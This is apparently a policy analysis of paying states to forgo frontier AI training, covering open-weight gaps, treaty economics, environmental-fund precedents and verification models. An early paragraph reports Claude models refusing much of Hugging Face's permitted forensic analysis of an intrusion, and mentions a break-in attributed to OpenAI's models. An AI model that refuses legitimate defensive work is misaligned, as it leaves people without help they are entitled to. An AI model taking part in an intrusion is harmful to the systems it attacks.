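A downloaded model can make up for most of the capability loss in some fields. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research. Closed models keep a clear lead in other fields. On a test in which experts grade professional work, Mozilla puts Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its answer about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A tax authority searching long case files would notice that difference, regardless of how far open models lag on average.

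Some security work is easier with an open model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. The company first tried Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. It then used a version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened. Brookings adds that open models can run locally, so they keep working when a cloud service or network connection fails.

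For offensive uses, a state may care more about matching its rivals' models than about having a good one, and the strongest capabilities may never be released publicly. If we include the two-month delay before release from the earlier example, the lag grows from three months to five and the illustrative loss rises from 2.8 to 4.4 units. A state that gives up training incurs this loss only if its own programme could have reached the same capabilities, but a defence ministry may be unwilling to assume that it couldn't have.

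Downloaded weights also give a state partial independence, because a foreign supplier can't withdraw them. A state that distrusts both American and Chinese developers has some choice too. According to PYMNTS, Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro. But downloading a model gives the state no authority over the people who build it. Schwab and colleagues point out that a state without a frontier developer has to govern models made by companies it can neither license nor tax. In their sample of twenty jurisdictions, only the European Union imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Leicht believes that such states risk becoming a "permanent periphery" that bears the disruption from AI and captures few of the gains. A promise never to train frontier models could make that position harder to leave.

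The EU's example shows that a large market can give a government some of this authority even without a frontier developer. A small country has no such market, so independence could be a larger part of its X, but such a country is also less likely to be able to build a frontier model.

The option to train later is worth most to a state that doubts open releases will continue. A right to withdraw from the agreement would formally preserve much of that option, but by the time the state withdrew, its skilled people may have left and its chips may be out of date, so it would resume training further behind than when it joined.

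### Why a low price makes agreement easier

When reservation prices are lower, the same payment attracts more states. Suppose three states value frontier AI at 10, 20 and 40 units a year, and X and T cancel for each. At a gap of 4 months, their reservation prices are 1.8, 3.6 and 7.3 units, so two of them would accept a payment of 5. At 12 months, the prices are 4.5, 9.0 and 18.0, and only one would accept.

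A shorter lag also makes it less costly for the payer to misjudge V. The payer doesn't know V and has good reason to suspect that the state exaggerates it. If the state claims a value of 30 when the true value is 20, the payer overpays by 1.8 units with a 4-month lag and by 4.5 with a 12-month lag. A government can also defend the deal more easily at home when its ministries, companies and universities can keep using models that are nearly the best.

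Economists already had reason, from work on environmental treaties, to be suspicious of agreements that everyone finds easy to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so states must want to join and stay. He found that when many countries share the resource, such agreements can achieve little more than states would separately.

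The reason is free riding, which Barrett (1995) illustrates in *The economics of international agreements* with an example of ten identical countries. Each country benefits from every country's pollution cuts but pays only for its own. Without an agreement, each earns 3,800. Under an agreement, signatories choose their cuts to maximise their joint benefit, while the other countries act alone. With three signatories, each signatory earns 4,600 and each outsider 6,200, because outsiders benefit from the extra cuts without paying for them. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining, less than the 6,200 it gets by staying out, so the agreement stops at three. It raises the total from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

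Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, many more countries can cooperate, but usually when they have less to gain from it. In one version of the model in the FAO report, lowering the cost of cutting pollution raises the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation from 67 to 102, but the gains from cooperation fall by more than half because the countries would have made more of the cuts anyway. The gains have to be judged relative to the size of the problem, since making both the quantity at stake and the unit cost ten times as large leaves the number of countries at 67 but makes the gains a hundred times as large.

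Wide membership alone does not show whether a treaty changed what countries do. About 150 countries signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992, and Barrett observes that near-universal signature would be expected whether the treaty achieved full cooperation or merely wrote down what countries were already going to do. The International Plant Protection Convention is a clearer case. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* counts 81 signatories, whose main obligation is to set up a national body that issues plant health certificates and regulates plant imports.

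A ban on frontier training could easily follow the same pattern. A hundred states without the chips to break it could sign at once, and the number of members would not show how many had changed course. But Barrett's basic model differs from the bargain here, since its countries all bear costs and nobody pays them to join. His treatment of biodiversity is closer, because there rich countries compensate poorer ones for the "full incremental costs" of conservation, meaning the costs beyond those the poorer countries would have accepted for their own benefit. The first bit of extra conservation requires almost no compensation, because each country already conserves up to the point where doing more is not quite worthwhile. In the same way, a state that was only just inclined to train has a reservation price near zero. Paying it changes its conduct for very little money, but the payer has to tell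 it apart from a state that was never going to train.

### High compliance and undemanding treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made a related argument about states that have already joined, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were answering scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties even without enforcement. These scholars concluded that breaches usually come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that help and discussion work better than punishment.

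Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion. They argue that states choose which treaties to sign and rarely negotiate ones they expect to break. They compare the conclusion to that of a school official who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in orchestras that have cut their rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

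A treaty's depth can be defined as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one model of a tariff agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit as the agreement gets deeper. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut in tariffs, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

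Downs and colleagues took their examples from arms control and the environment. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%, much as both sides had planned. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, often praised for saving the ozone layer, was ratified after most of the cuts in emissions had been made. Downs and colleagues cite Barrett and other economists who suspected that the protocol mainly recorded cuts that polluters were ready to make.

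For AI, this definition suggests looking at what a state was doing before it signed. Chip orders, electricity contracts and budgets for training runs are evidence that the state intended to train frontier models before the treaty changed its plans. If a state had none of these, even perfect compliance gives the payer almost no evidence that the treaty changed what the state did.

A treaty can be deep, however, even when the state loses little by joining it. A state that cancels an advanced training programme has departed a long way from its plans, even if open-weight models limit its loss to 3.6 units. Such treaties are probably uncommon, because a state with a low reservation price was close to indifferent about training, and a budget cut or a good open release might have led it to stop without any treaty.

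The managerial school also has some evidence that Downs and colleagues find hard to dismiss. The agreements that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War required large reductions but had few provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the agreements. That is reasonable, but it is also uncertain what states would have done without the treaties they cite as shallow.

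### Whether a shallow agreement can deepen

Later researchers have questioned whether states must choose between a treaty with many members and one with serious obligations. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off depends on every member having to adopt the same level of policy. When levels can differ, a new member with modest obligations doesn't force the others to weaken theirs. An AI agreement could therefore require more of states that already have large clusters. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, add that depth has several dimensions, so a treaty may be undemanding in one respect and strict in another. A state might accept detailed reporting on its chips more readily than a low training limit, or the reverse.

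*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) softens Barrett's 1994 result a little. It finds that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. Three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 can be few enough for others.

A shallow agreement may also be a worthwhile start. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, signatories cooperate only partly, and a coalition that begins small can grow over time. In that model, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave all countries better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups make shallower trade agreements at first because their members want different things, but expect this trade-off between breadth and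 depth to be absent from follow-up agreements. Scher and colleagues propose a similar sequence for AI, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the full restrictions later.

Downs and colleagues agree that cooperation can begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they doubt that it can go much further without more. When world trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, the new World Trade Organization could authorise retaliation unless all members objected, whereas under the old rules a single party to a dispute could block it. European integration deepened as the European Court of Justice gained power. If AI agreements follow the same pattern, states that lose 3.6 units by keeping their promise may keep it with little supervision, but a later agreement under which they lose 9.0 will need stronger penalties as well as larger payments.

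## Why anyone would pay for a small sacrifice

A state with a low reservation price would accept a small payment. Whether its promise is worth buying depends on the payer's gain, B, and on whether B shrinks along with the state's loss as open-weight models catch up with the frontier.

### Two payers, one promise

Two hypothetical payers show how much depends on this. As before, the numbers are an illustration made for this text. The state loses 3.6 units a year when the gap is 4 months and 9.0 when it is 12, and X and T cancel, so its loss is also its reservation price. Checking the promise costs the payer 1 unit a year at either gap. Since V now stands for the value of frontier AI, let C stand for the cost of checking. The surplus that the two sides can divide is then

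S = B − L(g) − C.

One payer always gains 1.2 times what the state loses. The other gains 6 units a year regardless of the size of the gap, because it cares only that one fewer state is racing.

| Payer's gain | Surplus at 4 months | Surplus at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 1.2 × L(g) | 4.3 − 3.6 − 1 = −0.3 | 10.8 − 9.0 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Constant, 6 | 6 − 3.6 − 1 = 1.4 | 6 − 9.0 − 1 = −4.0 |

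The small-gap paradox applies only to a payer whose gain is proportional, who should refuse the deal when the gap is 4 months and accept it when the gap is 12. A payer whose gain is constant should accept at 4 months and refuse at 12, because the promise is worth the same at either gap but costs much less when the gap is small.

Both payers break even when the state's loss is 5 units, at a gap of just under six months. This shared break-even point is a coincidence, but it means the two payers disagree across almost the whole of the current three-to-six-month range. A payer unsure which description fits it can assign each a probability. At four months, it breaks even if it gives the constant gain a chance of about one in six, because it would gain about five times as much if that description is right as it would lose if the other is. But if the constant gain were 4.5 units instead of 6, the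 deal would lose money at four months under either description.

### What the payer is afraid of

The argument that payers gain less as open-weight models approach the frontier is strongest for misuse, such as cyberattacks from the paid state. Attackers there can still use the best open-weight model, so the state's restraint denies them only the extra capabilities of a frontier model.

Any model the state would have trained will have an open-weight equivalent about g months later, so the payer is buying a delay of g months. If each month of delay is worth h to the payer, the promise is worth h × g, which is a third as much with a four-month gap as with a twelve-month gap. Four months can still be useful, for example to fix software flaws that a new model can exploit, but the payer may not need an agreement with this state to get that time.

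The case for a constant gain is that new dangerous capabilities appear at the frontier first. In July 2026, for example, the leading closed models produced browser exploits that Kimi K3 did not. A frontier developer may therefore be the first to have a capability nobody has prepared for, and must decide who gets it and with what safeguards. Each additional developer adds another chance that one of them decides badly or that somebody steals the weights.

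Suppose that each of five frontier developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one developer stops. With ten developers, it falls from 9.6% to 8.7%. In both cases, removing one developer lowers the risk by about one percentage point, regardless of the age of the best open-weight model. Real developers pose different levels of risk. A newcomer may be less careful than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it may also have too few chips to produce anything both new and dangerous.

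The argument about racing also doesn't depend directly on the gap. Clare and colleagues point out that being first with a new system can bring market share and geopolitical influence, so competitors may take more risks than is good for everyone. They suggest that frontier states could offer others a share of the benefits, so that those states would lose less by not coming first. If the offer is credible, a state may do better to cut its AI investment and accept its share than to enter a risky contest.

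However, they also cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes racing worse, because it brings laggards close enough to think they can win. Good open-weight models could have the same effect. A state that would never have started from nothing might try if it could begin with a model four months behind the frontier. In that case, the payer would gain more from having one fewer racer when the gap is small than when it is large. The effect is probably modest, since a state doesn't learn how to build the next model from published weights.

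A more serious doubt is whether the forgoing state would put pressure on other developers if it did train. American and Chinese developers mainly race each other, and a country with 2,000 chips would hardly speed them up. For such a state, a constant gain of 6 units looks too high. It is more plausible for a coalition of middle powers with the $500 billion Leicht thinks a joint frontier effort would need.

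A payer may also want things that have little to do with safety. Clare and colleagues mention diplomatic support, help with enforcing export controls, and markets for the payer's own companies. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares sharing AI benefits to foreign aid, as a way for the United States and China to compete for influence. These gains don't shrink as open-weight models get closer to the frontier either, but the payer could get them through ordinary aid or trade deals. They may explain why a government overpays for a promise not to train, but they don't justify asking for the promise or spending money to check it.

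As open-weight models get closer to the frontier, paying a state to forgo frontier training tends to do less to reduce misuse of existing capabilities. The reduction in risk from accidents, theft and racing at the frontier stays closer to constant, provided the state could really have become a frontier developer.

### Reimbursing the loss or splitting the surplus

When the payer has the constant gain and the gap is four months, any price between 3.6 and 5.0 units leaves both sides at least as well off as without a deal. The state refuses any price below 3.6, and above 5.0 the payer would spend more than 6 in total, including checking.

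One way to choose a price is to reimburse the state for its loss, so that P = L(g) = 3.6. The payer then keeps the entire surplus of 1.4. Another is to split the surplus evenly:

P = L(g) + S/2 = 3.6 + 0.7 = 4.3.

Reimbursement is easier to defend to taxpayers because the payer can show which cost it covered. But it leaves the state no better off than it would be outside the agreement, and if the negotiators overlooked even a small cost, the state is worse off for having joined. An even split gives the state an extra 0.7 units, and so a reason to sign the agreement and stay in it.

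The two rules also create different incentives to lie. If the state claims a loss of 4.6 instead of 3.6, it gains one unit under reimbursement and half a unit under an even split. The payer has no reason to misstate its gain under reimbursement, since the price doesn't depend on it. Under an even split, a payer that claims to gain only 5 units lowers the price from 4.3 to 3.8. If both sides misreport in this way, the surplus appears to be 5 − 4.6 − 1 = −0.6, and they may abandon a deal whose true surplus is 1.4.

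Another difficulty arises when several countries would benefit from the state's restraint, because each would prefer that the others pay for it. Suppose that three countries would each gain 2 units, and that the payment and inspections cost 4.6. Their combined gain of 6 exceeds the cost, but none of them would cover it alone. Barrett found the same free riding among polluters, but here it occurs among the states that pay. They need a common fund, or at least an agreement on how to split the cost.

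### Restraint that would have happened anyway

These calculations assume that the state would train a frontier model if nobody paid it, which is true only if its reservation price, R, is positive. The payer with the constant gain can't afford the promise if R is more than 5, so it can buy additional restraint only when R is between 0 and 5.

This gives the following results for the previous section's three example states, which differed in how their other benefits from training compared with its cost.

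| X − T | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | R = −0.4, holds back anyway | R = 5.0, only just affordable |
| 0 | R = 3.6, worth paying | R = 9.0, too expensive |
| +4 | R = 7.6, too expensive | R = 13.0, too expensive |

When open-weight models are twelve months behind the frontier, the state worth paying is one that wants the capability but finds the cost of training almost prohibitive. When the gap is four months, that state has already given up on training, and the one worth paying values skills, prestige or independence about as much as training costs. Such states are harder to identify. A payer can estimate a training budget from chip orders and electricity contracts, but it has no comparable way to estimate how much a government cares about prestige.

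The payer faces a self-selection problem because the states that would never have trained are the most eager to sign. Suppose that ten states apply. Four would otherwise train and would each accept no less than 3.6, while the other six would hold back anyway. If the payer offers 4.3 to each state and spends 1 on checking each, it pays 53 units for a gain of 24. Lowering the offer to 3 reduces the net loss from 29 units to 24, but the four states that intended to train withdraw and the other six stay, so the payer gains nothing from the payments. To break even at a price of 4.3, the payer would need at least 88% of the signatories to be states that would otherwise have trained. At 3.6, it would need 77%.

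This brings back the small-gap paradox even for a payer with a constant gain. As the gap closes, each promise gets cheaper, but more states decide on their own that training isn't worth the money, so a larger share of applicants are offering to forgo training they had already ruled out. A payer that can't tell them from states that would otherwise train could lose money when the gap is four months, even though paying any one state that would otherwise train is a good deal.

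Paying only states with a real programme gives other states a reason to start one. Suppose a government can assemble a convincing programme for 12 units, 9 of which go on chips it wants anyway for running open-weight models. Appearing serious then costs it only 3 extra units, which is less than the first year's payment of 4.3. If the government signs, the payer has paid to remove a competitor that its own offer created. If talks fail, the government has the chips and the staff and may decide to use them for frontier training.

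If the payer counts only programmes that existed before a cut-off date already in the past, nobody can build one just to qualify. But a state that becomes able to train two years later gets nothing for holding back, although its restraint may be just as valuable. Environmental agreements involving money have faced all of these problems.

### The Multilateral Fund and incremental costs

Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries pay developing countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the payments have also helped them reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The money comes from the protocol's Multilateral Fund, which reimburses "agreed incremental costs", meaning a country's extra costs of complying.

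The protocol's parties listed these costs in UNEP's *Annex VIII*, including patents, new equipment, retraining, and the early retirement of factories. The annex also requires assessors to choose the most cost-effective option, avoid double counting, and take savings into account. Taking savings into account has the same effect as subtracting T from the reservation price. The guidelines for HFC producers also allow payments for lost profits and for workers who lose their jobs (Multilateral Fund, 2025). Neither list includes prestige or strategic independence, so the reimbursement covers only the parts of X that an accountant could check.

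*Annex VIII* also treats an owner's loss as smaller if the plant could serve another purpose. A state that stops training AI can still use its 2,000 H100s to run downloaded models, so a payer following the same rules would cover cancelled contracts and severance pay but very little of the cost of the chips.

The Fund limits exaggerated claims by capping what it pays for each kilogram of HFCs that a manufacturer stops using. The cap is $13.76 for makers of household refrigerators and $9.00 for makers of polyurethane foam, with higher limits for small companies. Countries that use very little get small fixed sums. For example, a country that uses less than 15 tonnes a year to service equipment can receive $135,000 towards its first 10% cut, but it still has to show that it needs the money. An AI fund could similarly offer states without large clusters a modest sum for reporting on their chips,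 which would make self-selection much less expensive.

Since 1991, the Fund has approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects. These have eliminated 498,605 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by how much damage each does, at roughly $8,600 a tonne. The target in the project plans was 488,766 tonnes. This is good evidence that recipients did what they had agreed to do, but weaker evidence that the money caused the cuts, because the plans don't show how much the same factories would have cut without it. Downs and colleagues had the same doubt about the protocol as a whole.

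The Fund's cut-off dates for HFCs are surprisingly generous. It counts capacity in place by the start of 2020 or, for a second group of countries, the start of 2024. Both dates fall more than three years after governments adopted the amendment, so a company could have built an HFC production line in 2018 and still qualified for help converting it. The temptation to build a chemical plant just for the payment is limited, because plants take time to build and their products have real buyers. A three-year gap would be far too long for AI, because a state could assemble a cluster, sign the agreement and collect the payment in that time.

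The Fund's size also depends on what the payers will contribute. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts its budget for 2024 to 2026 at a record $965 million. During the negotiations for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that the treaty's technical panel estimated countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November 2026, governments settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, according to a later allAfrica report. Even when the rule is to reimburse costs, payment depends on the next budget, so a state that gives up frontier training would have to consider whether its payments might shrink in the same way.

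The comparison with AI fails mainly because the Fund pays for a one-time conversion. A refrigerator factory that switches coolants still makes equally useful refrigerators, and its owner would have to spend money to switch back. The technical panel therefore expects the need for funding to fall to between $600 million and $700 million for 2033 to 2035. A state without a frontier model, however, loses L(g) every year. At a four-month gap, reimbursing the state for ten years would cost 36 units, and it could still resume training afterward.

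Payers may also gain less from a partial cut in AI training than from a partial cut in chemicals. Each tonne of a given chemical does about the same damage, so cutting half the tonnes gives roughly half the benefit, and payers can buy reductions a little at a time. But if payers fear a new dangerous capability, halving a frontier programme may leave most of the danger in place.

### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

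HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the coolant HCFC-22. Over a century, it traps more than 14,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and destroying it is one of the most cost-effective climate measures available, according to *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*, a UNIDO release on Zawya. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market set up by the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying the gas and sell them to buyers in richer countries.

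Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and its price did not depend on what the factory had spent. Suppose, in round numbers, that making 100 kilograms of HCFC-22 also produces 3 kilograms of HFC-23. At a factor of 14,000, destroying those 3 kilograms counts as 42 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $10 a credit, this brings in $420, or $4.20 for every kilogram of coolant. If the coolant sells for less than that, the factory brings in more from destroying the waste than from selling the coolant.

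A factory in that position has a reason to make extra coolant, or to run the process less cleanly, so that it has more gas to destroy. Critics objected to this, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013. In the illustrative model, the equivalent mistake would be to pay the state 5.0, the most the promise could be worth to the payer, when the state's loss is 3.6. The difference between value and cost was far larger for HFC-23, and so was the reward for producing more of the gas.

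The Multilateral Fund now pays the cost of destroying the gas, preventing it from forming, or turning it into something harmless. The Kigali Amendment also requires countries to control it, so a factory no longer earns more by having more of it. This removes most of the windfall but doesn't guarantee that factories destroy the gas. KT Press reports that the HFC-23 emissions countries declare don't match the amounts scientists infer from the atmosphere. In 2025, the Fund's executive committee asked for a summary of scientific studies relevant to HFC-23 in China and began preparing pilot projects for new monitoring stations.

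The HFC-23 case shows the risk of paying more for a larger threat. If the payment rises with the number of chips a state could devote to training, the state has a reason to buy chips. The danger would be smaller for a frontier programme than it was for HFC-23, because a factory that already makes HCFC-22 gets extra HFC-23 as waste gas almost for free, while a credible frontier run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The temptation to build up a threat for the payment is strongest for partial programmes, in which most of the spending goes on chips that the state can use anyway.

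HFC-23 is also useless to the factory, which gives up nothing by destroying it. A state might want the frontier model it forgoes, so reimbursing only its direct expenses could leave it worse off.

### Norway's payments to Guyana

Guyana is the closest parallel to a state with little to give up. Forests cover 85% of the country, and almost 90% of its roughly 750,000 people live on a narrow strip of coast, according to Mongabay's *Guyana focuses deforestation prevention efforts on conservation and management* (2017). The forest had been largely undisturbed for centuries, yet in 2009 Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million if it kept annual deforestation below 0.056% from 2010 to 2015. The agreement was an early example of REDD+, a UN-supported scheme in which rich countries pay poorer ones to protect forests.

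*No Forest Left Behind* (da Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2007) made the argument for paying countries that had never cut down much forest. The leading proposals at the time left them out because they rewarded only reductions in deforestation. NICFI, the Norwegian government's climate and forest initiative, gives a practical reason to include them. If only countries with high deforestation are paid to stop, loggers and miners may move to countries that are not paid. The equivalent for AI would be developers moving their chips and researchers to a state outside the agreement. A payer might therefore have reason to sign up states with no AI programme of their own, though a rule against hosting foreign developers would probably do more to prevent such moves than a general promise of restraint.

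In *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss*, Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019) tried to determine whether Norway's money changed anything, which is known as additionality. They needed to estimate what would have happened in Guyana without the payments. According to Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019), they used satellite images with a resolution of 30 metres to track tree cover from 2000 to 2017. They then combined data from other heavily forested countries with little deforestation, such as Suriname and Gabon, into a "synthetic Guyana" without a payment programme. Researchers using this method choose a mixture that closely follows the real country before the programme begins, and treat any later difference as the programme's effect.

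Roopsind and colleagues found that Guyana lost 35% less tree cover from 2010 to 2015 than it would have without payments to protect its forests, which avoided about 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. During this period, high gold prices were encouraging mining, the country's main cause of deforestation. So Guyana changed its behaviour even though it had appeared to have nothing to give up. Past restraint doesn't prove that a state will keep holding back, and this may also apply to a state that has never trained a frontier model but is getting richer and buying chips.

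Norway eventually paid Guyana nearly $200 million, according to Winrock's *Saving the forests*, or roughly $15 for each additional tonne. It agreed on $5 a tonne with Indonesia. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022) estimate in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* that, at $5 a tonne, Indonesia's reductions were worth far more than the payment Norway proposed. Comparing the two deals is a little unfair to Guyana's, because Norway was also paying for better management of the forest sector. Still, the difference in price fits the idea that a payer buys less additional restraint per dollar when much of the restraint would have happened anyway.

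Roopsind and colleagues also found that tree cover loss rose after the payments ended, though Guyana's government rejected this finding. Even if it is correct, the end of the payments may not be the only cause. CIFOR, an international forestry research centre, notes that in 2015 the government changed and companies found large offshore oil and gas fields, which made Guyana's commitment to REDD+ less certain. If ending the payments did cause the rise, that supports the claim that they had worked, since ending ineffective payments should have changed nothing. It also means that Norway had bought restraint only for as long as it kept paying.

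Any such payment needs a baseline, the amount of deforestation to expect without it. A baseline based on past deforestation gives almost nothing to countries like Guyana, which have had little. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* (Dezécache, Salles and Hérault, 2018) warns that if forecasts are used instead, such countries could predict enormous losses and then collect large payments for doing nothing. Norway's 2019 agreement with Gabon is stricter, paying $10 for each tonne by which emissions fall below the recent average, and only after the result is checked, according to AFP's *Paying countries not to chop down forests works, study shows* (2019).

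Neither kind of baseline works well for AI. Under Gabon's rule, only states that already train frontier models could earn anything, which rewards them for having started. Under a forecast, any government could announce a national programme and ask for money to cancel it. The best compromise is probably to use evidence that predates the offer and is expensive to fake, such as signed power contracts.

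Roopsind and colleagues could also draw on seventeen years of satellite images and several similar countries. A payer in an AI agreement would have neither, because few states are close to being able to train a frontier model and no public record shows what each would have done. The payer would have to judge additionality in advance and might never learn whether it was right. Deforestation is also gradual, so if a payer is wrong about Guyana, some trees are lost each year and it can adjust the terms, whereas a state that had seemed unlikely to train a frontier model could finish one within a few months.

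## Whether a small gap makes verification unnecessary

A payer that has bought a state's promise must still meet the compliance condition by checking closely enough that the state would not gain from cheating. When open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, the state has little to gain from secret training, which is a reason for lighter checks. But it can also start from a nearly frontier model and reach the frontier sooner, which gives inspectors less time to notice.

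### When a small penalty is enough

A state that cheats avoids the cost of following the rules, K, and may gain something extra, G, by advancing while others hold back. It has to spend H on hiding what it does. If the other parties conclude that it has cheated, it suffers a penalty, F, which could be a fine, lost payments or lost access to chips. They reach that conclusion with probability p_cheat if the state has cheated and, by mistake, with probability p_honest if it has not. Only the difference between these probabilities deters cheating, because a state that expects the same punishment either way has no reason to comply. Keeping the promise is the better choice when

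F > (G + K − H) / (p_cheat − p_honest).

In an invented example, G is 0.35, K is 0.20, H is 0.10, and the two probabilities are 50% and 6%. The smallest penalty that deters cheating is 0.45 / 0.44, or 1.02. If a smaller gap cuts G and K to a quarter of these values and changes nothing else, the minimum penalty falls to 0.0375 / 0.44, or 0.09, a twelfth of what it was. The parties could instead keep the penalty at 1.02 and inspect far less, since a p_cheat of just under 10% would be enough to deter cheating.

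This is a good argument for light verification, but it depends heavily on the hiding cost staying at 0.10. The state's gain from cheating falls by three quarters, and the hiding cost then cancels most of what remains. If the hiding cost also fell by three quarters, the minimum penalty would be 0.26. Such a fall is plausible, because a state with a smaller gap to close has to hide its project for less time. Light inspection also produces poor evidence. If it had a 10% chance of producing a finding against a cheating state and a 6% chance against an honest one, and as many states cheated as complied, nearly four in ten findings would be against honest states.

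The penalty for cheating may also shrink with the gap. In the illustration made for this text, the state loses 3.6 units a year at a gap of 4 months, and a payer that splits the surplus evenly pays it 4.3. Cheating recovers the 3.6 units. If a state caught cheating loses only the payment, and we ignore hiding costs and mistaken findings, the chance of getting caught has to be at least 3.6 / 4.3, or 84%, to deter cheating. If the payer only reimburses the loss, the chance has to be 100% whatever the gap, because the payment always equals what the state gains by cheating.

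A small gap makes deterrence easier if the state has something else to lose. Suppose that a state caught cheating also loses 10 units because its suppliers stop selling it chips. The required chance of detection falls to 3.6 / 14.3, or 25%. At a gap of 12 months, with a payment again 0.7 above the loss, the required chance is 9.0 / 19.7, or 46%. But the state has to believe the threat. It will believe that the payer would stop payments, since that saves the payer money, but it may doubt that the payer would cut off chip sales, since that hurts the payer's own companies.

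### Less time to catch a state near the frontier

These calculations take the chance of detection as given. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes it depend on how much time inspectors have. In its model, a leader and a follower both agree to stop advancing their AI. If the follower secretly resumes, it progresses both through its own research and through diffusion, picking up what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

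Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Catching up takes twice as long as the initial lag because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from diffusion but has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. The response window, w, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example, so w is also 12 months.

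The temptation to break out depends on what each outcome is worth. Gan uses a separate scale, unrelated to the units of money above. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of the control if neither pulls ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

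- 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 for each country if both pause
- 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for a country whose breakout goes unanswered
- 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 for each country in a race

A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if somebody does, because the other country then restarts. Complying is at least as good if the chance of timely detection is 32% or more (0.7 / 2.2).

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. The chance of at least one discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this to 32% or more and solving for m gives

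m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383.

ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average, which is fairly light monitoring.

The participation condition limits how much monitoring the countries will accept. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. Neither will therefore agree to an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout equals this limit when the window is 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. Gan calls this the critical window. If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would lower each country's payoff by more than it gains from cooperating.

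A more capable follower can easily fall below that threshold. Gan considers one that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on diffusion. It catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring (0.087), well above the affordable 0.056.

For a follower that relies on its own research, Gan's formula for the catch-up time at the start of a pause works out to

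w = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−g/12)) / κ).

Here g is the follower's lag in months, which equals the open-weight gap if the follower starts from the best public model and can build on it. The follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's is κ (kappa). Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles research capacity, so a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute has a κ of one half. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower with equal capacity can make in 4.4 months the progress that took the leader six.

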